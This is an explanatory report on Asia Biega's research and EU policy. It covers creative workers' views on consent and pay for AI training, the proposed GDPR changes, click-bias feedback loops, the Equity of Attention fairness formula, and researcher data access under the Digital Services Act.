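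Almost all of them wanted companies to ask for their consent. To consent meaningfully, they would need time to decide and would need to know how a company planned to use their work and for how long, including after they left. But employees may not be free to refuse. One software engineer said that workers "can't really tell them they can't use our code". Consent can also become outdated. Another engineer was comfortable with training because the tools were still weak, but would be much more reluctant if they could threaten his job prospects. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so a worker who consented once, at the start of a contract, may now face something quite different from what she agreed to.

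Kyi and colleagues therefore propose that companies ask workers for consent again as the technology and working conditions change, and that the law protect workers from any disadvantage if they refuse. Where individuals have too little power, bodies such as works councils could give or withhold consent on their behalf. Under their proposal, if a worker later refused, companies would not have to remove her work from models they had already trained. This is practical because retraining can be expensive, but it leaves the worker competing with a model trained on her work.

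Participants were more divided on credit. Some wanted recognition, while others thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter or that the credit belonged to their employer. Others wanted to avoid it. One designer feared that a far-right group could generate political images from his work, and that a credit would then tie his name to something he had no control over. The researchers look to authors' moral rights, which in countries such as France and Germany include the right to claim authorship, to publish anonymously and to object to distortions of a work. They don't know how developers could preserve attribution through the many steps of building a model, especially when training on synthetic data, and they call for new legal frameworks.

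All 20 participants wanted compensation. Many employees thought their salary was enough while they worked for the company, but wanted more if it kept using their work after they left. A single payment could leave a writer with nothing while a publisher keeps profiting from derivatives. Money may not be enough for personal projects. One designer didn't mind a company training on the designs he made for work but "would be mad" if it used his personal ones.

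The researchers suggest that unions and professional associations set standard rates and draft model contracts, possibly with royalties. They also mention "data dividends", which would share the gains from AI among the people who contributed to it, but there is no agreed way to price each contribution. The people who most need collective bargaining often can't use it. Freelancers in the study had already lost work to AI, but in many countries competition law stops them from negotiating together.

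The participants were about 29 years old on average and came from the researchers' networks and the freelance platform Fiverr. All seven programmers were employees, so it is hard to separate the effects of their profession from those of having a secure job. The interviews are good evidence that the 3 Cs can backfire, but they are not good evidence of what creative workers as a whole would choose.

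### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon make consent less important for AI training. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The part that postpones AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are not yet law.

In the member states' version, a new Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. AI companies often do this already, but its legality was disputed, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. The article would settle the dispute in their favor. People would keep their right to object, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

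The privacy campaign group noyb considers this right a weak safeguard. noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the change as "digital expropriation" and argues that the law would assume that the company's interest prevails. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that the Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the negotiations, defended the agreement as maintaining high standards for privacy. The disagreement is about whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights in each case. The new article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which requires that weighing, so noyb's claim that processing would "automatically be lawful" may be overstated. But once the law names AI development as a use of this legal basis, a regulator will probably find it harder to rule against a company.

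The member states also rejected a Commission proposal that websites respect a consent choice users make once, for instance in their browser. This could have made many deceptive notices pointless, and Kyi and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that automated consent could help against deceptive design. The member states would instead let sites skip consent for more purposes, such as audience measurement and security, and would stop them from repeating a request for four months after a user answers. Rudl reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position.

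The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the member states and the Commission. In early October its political camps still disagreed widely, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The current GDPR applies until they reach a deal.

If Article 88bis passes in its present form, developers will have a clearer rule to follow. But data protection law would no longer give creative workers the right to be asked for consent, which almost all of them wanted, even where their work contains personal data. Copyright would still apply. People would have to protect themselves by objecting. Nearly every site in the 2022 crawl allowed this, but many made it tedious. Objecting to AI training could be even harder because, as noyb points out, the article would also cover decades-old posts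 and people who have never been customers of an AI company, and they may never see a notice that lets them opt out.

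## Accountability of search and recommendation platforms

Besides consent notices and data minimization, Biega has worked on what platforms show their users. Her fullest account of this work in her own words is in an episode of *Consequential*, a Carnegie Mellon University podcast. The episode is undated, but a host refers to a US eviction moratorium of September 2020 as "last September", so it probably dates from early 2021, before the EU adopted the DSA.

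### Why platforms have power over users

Biega argues that because a search engine can show each user only a tiny portion of its large collection, platforms have "a huge power to determine what's relevant, what's high quality, what's reliable". Knowledge of how these systems work is also implicit and scattered, so even people with the right training struggle to understand them. She concludes that this "imbalance in the know-how" lets platforms influence users in all kinds of ways.

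Platforms select what people see, much as library staff decide what goes on the shelves. But anyone can look at a library's shelves, while only its recipient can see a personalized feed. The argument for outside scrutiny therefore depends mostly on her second point.

Biega describes nudging as a tactic "to influence people's behavior in a controlled way" and says it should not be used lightly. She says researchers and developers often overlook that "technology is never neutral", least of all the interface that presents information. Some result has to come first, and every switch has to start either on or off. Since every interface influences people, her warning seems to be aimed at deliberate steering toward a behavior the designer has chosen. She doesn't reject such steering in every case, since she co-wrote a 2020 paper on nudging donors toward more equitable giving.

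### How biased clicks train the system

In the podcast, Biega distinguishes between bias in the range of topics a system presents, in whose work it shows, and in how users behave. Many systems record what people click and how long they look at it, and use this to infer what is relevant. If people's clicks reflect personal or societal prejudice, the system learns the prejudice and repeats it in later results, which then attract more clicks.

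Suppose recruiters on a job site click on men's profiles slightly more often than on equally good women's profiles. The site uses clicks to estimate relevance, so it moves the men's profiles up. Those profiles then get more clicks because they are higher on the page, and the site counts these clicks as further evidence of relevance. A small initial difference can grow this way even if no recruiter becomes more prejudiced.

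Biega calls correcting the data "one potential solution" but wants changes at a "more systemic level". On the job site, correcting the data could mean giving less weight to clicks a profile gets because of its position. The site could also change its model to account for how rankings and clicks affect each other over time, change its output, for example by rotating equally good candidates, or redesign the interface so that recruiters see qualifications before names and photos. Biega gives no examples herself and doesn't say which step works best, but cleaning the data once is unlikely to be enough because the loop keeps adding biased clicks.

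### A formula for fair attention

To hold a job site to account for its rankings, someone has to define what a fair one would look like. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, set out the formula behind the rule in Biega's thesis that attention should be proportional to relevance. For any two people, 1 and 2, over a series of rankings:

A₁ / R₁ = A₂ / R₂

A is the total attention a person has received, and R is the total of that person's relevance scores. The paper scales attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 across all the people in a ranking.

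Suppose a recruiter's search returns two candidates, Anna and Ben, who each have a relevance of 0.5. The top position gets two thirds of the recruiter's attention and the second gets one third. If the site always lists Anna first, after 100 searches she has received 66.7 units of attention and Ben 33.3, although each deserved 50. The paper measures unfairness by adding up these gaps, which gives 33.3. If the site alternates the two, the unfairness falls to zero and the results are no worse for recruiters.

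Fairness makes some rankings worse when the candidates differ in relevance. If Anna's relevance is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4, she should come first in 80% of searches, so the recruiter sees the weaker candidate first in the other 20%. For each new search, the method therefore looks for the order that most reduces the accumulated unfairness without lowering the ranking's quality below a set limit. Under the strictest limit, it can only swap people with equal scores.

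The researchers tested this on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance scores. When they ranked purely by rating, unfairness rose steadily with every search. Reordering without a quality limit limited the increase. Because many listings had the same rating, even strict quality limits allowed some improvement. But on artificial data where relevance dropped off steeply and only the top result received attention, the method could change nothing if each ranking had to keep at least half its quality.

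These were simulations in which a formula, rather than real guests, assigned the attention. They show that a platform could spread attention more evenly, but not what hosts would gain from it. Fairness over time can also come too late, for example for someone who needs a job this month. If the top result received all the attention, it would take 3,944 searches to give each of the 3,944 Boston listings one turn.

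A more serious problem is that the formula uses the platform's relevance scores to measure how much attention people deserve. If biased clicks have lowered women's scores, the site can satisfy the formula while giving women less attention than they should get. Biega and colleagues are explicit about this assumption. They suggest giving everyone equal attention, regardless of relevance, when a platform suspects bias it can't correct, but this requires someone to notice the bias first.

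In 2019 and 2020, Biega co-organized the Fair Ranking track at TREC, an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which teams test their systems on common data. According to the publication list on her website, she later co-wrote papers about measuring exposure when a system varies its rankings at random, and about estimating fairness when relevance judgments are incomplete. Other researchers have used the 2018 measure. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (2023) builds on it and combines fairness with privacy.

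### What platforms must assess under EU law

To calculate this measure for a real platform, an outsider would need the rankings, the relevance scores and an estimate of how much attention each position gets. Companies hold nearly all of this information. The DSA gives outsiders some ways to find out more, but Biega's link to it is indirect. Her 2025 keynote abstract refers to systemic risks without naming the law. That phrase also isn't evidence that she holds views on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

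According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the yearly assessment of systemic risks must cover a service's design, functioning and use, including its algorithms. A recommender can therefore count as a source of risk even if every item it recommends is legal. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines.

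The companies write the assessments themselves, which affects what the documents contain. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the documents do not establish whether users are safe. TikTok reported labeling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated within a year, but it was unclear whether those were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. X is under investigation over sexualized images made with its own chatbot, Grok, but it mostly described the risk of such images as coming from content made elsewhere.

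Outside checks sometimes work better. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, saying this would drive people to less safe sites and create privacy risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The European Commission has also begun to challenge the quality of platforms' risk assessments. In a preliminary finding published on 3 December 2026, it accused Meta of failing to properly assess the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). That risk had stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still respond before the Commission decides.

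The European Commission believes that TikTok's recommendation algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", and outsiders can't easily tell who is right without access to data.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the DSA is the closest the law comes to correcting the imbalance Biega described. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has let researchers who study systemic risks request public data, such as posts and view counts, directly from the platforms. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as the results of a platform's internal experiments. The Commission adopted the detailed rules for access to non-public data in July 2025, and the application portal opened that October, according to *Puppets or partners?*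 (2026).

Access to non-public data has been slow. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, expected the first decisions in late February 2026. By mid-September, the authorities had approved no requests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. Researchers must apply separately for each platform and supply a data management plan and a data protection impact assessment. The authority in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland, makes the final decision. Researchers must also work out what data to request, because the data catalogues that platforms have to publish are still superficial.

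Public data is easier to obtain, but it has large gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran one automated account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended, then looked for them through the official research tools. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

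The Instagram figure is already out of date. For much of the study, Meta's tool left out accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, but Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the posts. Neither tool covers Stories or live streams, and both leave out fields that appear to record whether the platform flagged a post or limited its reach. Posts also disappear over time, and by 4 March 2025 only 54% of the political posts on TikTok were still online, compared with 79% of the others. These percentages come from one account per platform and don't describe what users in general see, but they show that the missing posts are not a random sample.

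In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in a case that covered researchers' access to data. X then promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop prohibiting them from collecting it automatically. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 even though the Board for Digital Services, which advises it, had found it insufficient, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan.

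The Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to access data and left them with incomplete data. On 30 November 2026, it made Meta's commitments on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention access for researchers.

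A platform could instead run the tests itself on questions that researchers supply. Pierri and colleagues report that some companies told them they would prefer this, but cite research that Meta carried out with outside academics around the 2020 US election. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms at the time, which the published work did not reveal, so its platforms looked better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. Outsiders who depend on a company to run the analysis may not know what else it has changed.

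### Privacy, trade secrets and the limits of one measure

Platforms object that their data is sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. Bruns notes that the same companies regularly sell such data to paying customers, which weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. Someone who deletes a post may have good reasons for not wanting it kept in a university's dataset, and Biega's doctoral work treated unwanted exposure as a harm in itself. Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available on the platform. This protects those users but removes evidence of what the platforms recommended.

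According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), researchers also have to spend time justifying why their data processing is in the public interest, and the GDPR can slow or limit parts of a study. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also requires data requests to be necessary and proportionate. But *Puppets or partners?* warns that researchers who have never seen a platform's internal data will struggle to specify which parts they need. Companies face the same problem with data minimization, although they can look at their own records.

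Trade secrets are a better argument against publishing a ranking algorithm than against showing data to vetted researchers, who can work in a secure environment. Some audits don't need real users' data, as Bekavac and Mayer showed by using automated accounts. These accounts can record what a platform recommends but not why, so they can't replace access to internal data.

Even with full access, one fairness measure would not be enough. The 2018 formula adds up the gaps between the attention people receive and the attention their relevance merits, so ten people who each miss one unit of attention count the same as one person who misses ten. It also protects only the people being ranked. A video platform could divide attention among creators in exact proportion to relevance and still steer a depressed teenager toward videos about self-harm. Nor does the formula determine who should count as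 a single subject. If a platform adds up relevance by company, large companies get more exposure, and *Equity of Attention* leaves policymakers to decide whether that is fair.

Biega doesn't treat the formula as a complete test. In the podcast she lists several kinds of bias, and her group also studies harms to well-being. A regulator would need separate measures for these. Those measures can conflict, for example when protecting viewers means showing some creators' work less often.

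### When not to build

All of these remedies assume that the system should exist. Biega helped organize a plenary at the 2020 FAccT conference (then called FAT*), "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy", about deciding against a system, which her website calls technology refusal. The title names three points at which a team can stop. Stopping costs little at the design stage, when the team has little evidence of harm. The team knows more by the time the system is ready to deploy, but it has then spent money it would like to recover.

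Refusal matters most when a system's purpose is the problem. For example, a website could rank tenants by how unlikely they are to complain about repairs and distribute landlords' attention in proportion to that score. Better data or a fairer ranking would only make the site better at favoring tenants who won't complain, which it shouldn't do at all.

Refusing to build a system also deprives people of any benefits it would have brought, and a less careful company may build it anyway. The plenary's title does not show how Biega weighs these drawbacks or which systems she would refuse. She also took part in an expert roundtable on governing facial recognition in Canada, but her website doesn't give her position.

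Under the DSA, the Commission can order changes to a large platform that is already running and impose fines, but the threshold for a ban is very high. According to Peers, the platform would essentially have to refuse to remove illegal content, and a court would have to be involved.
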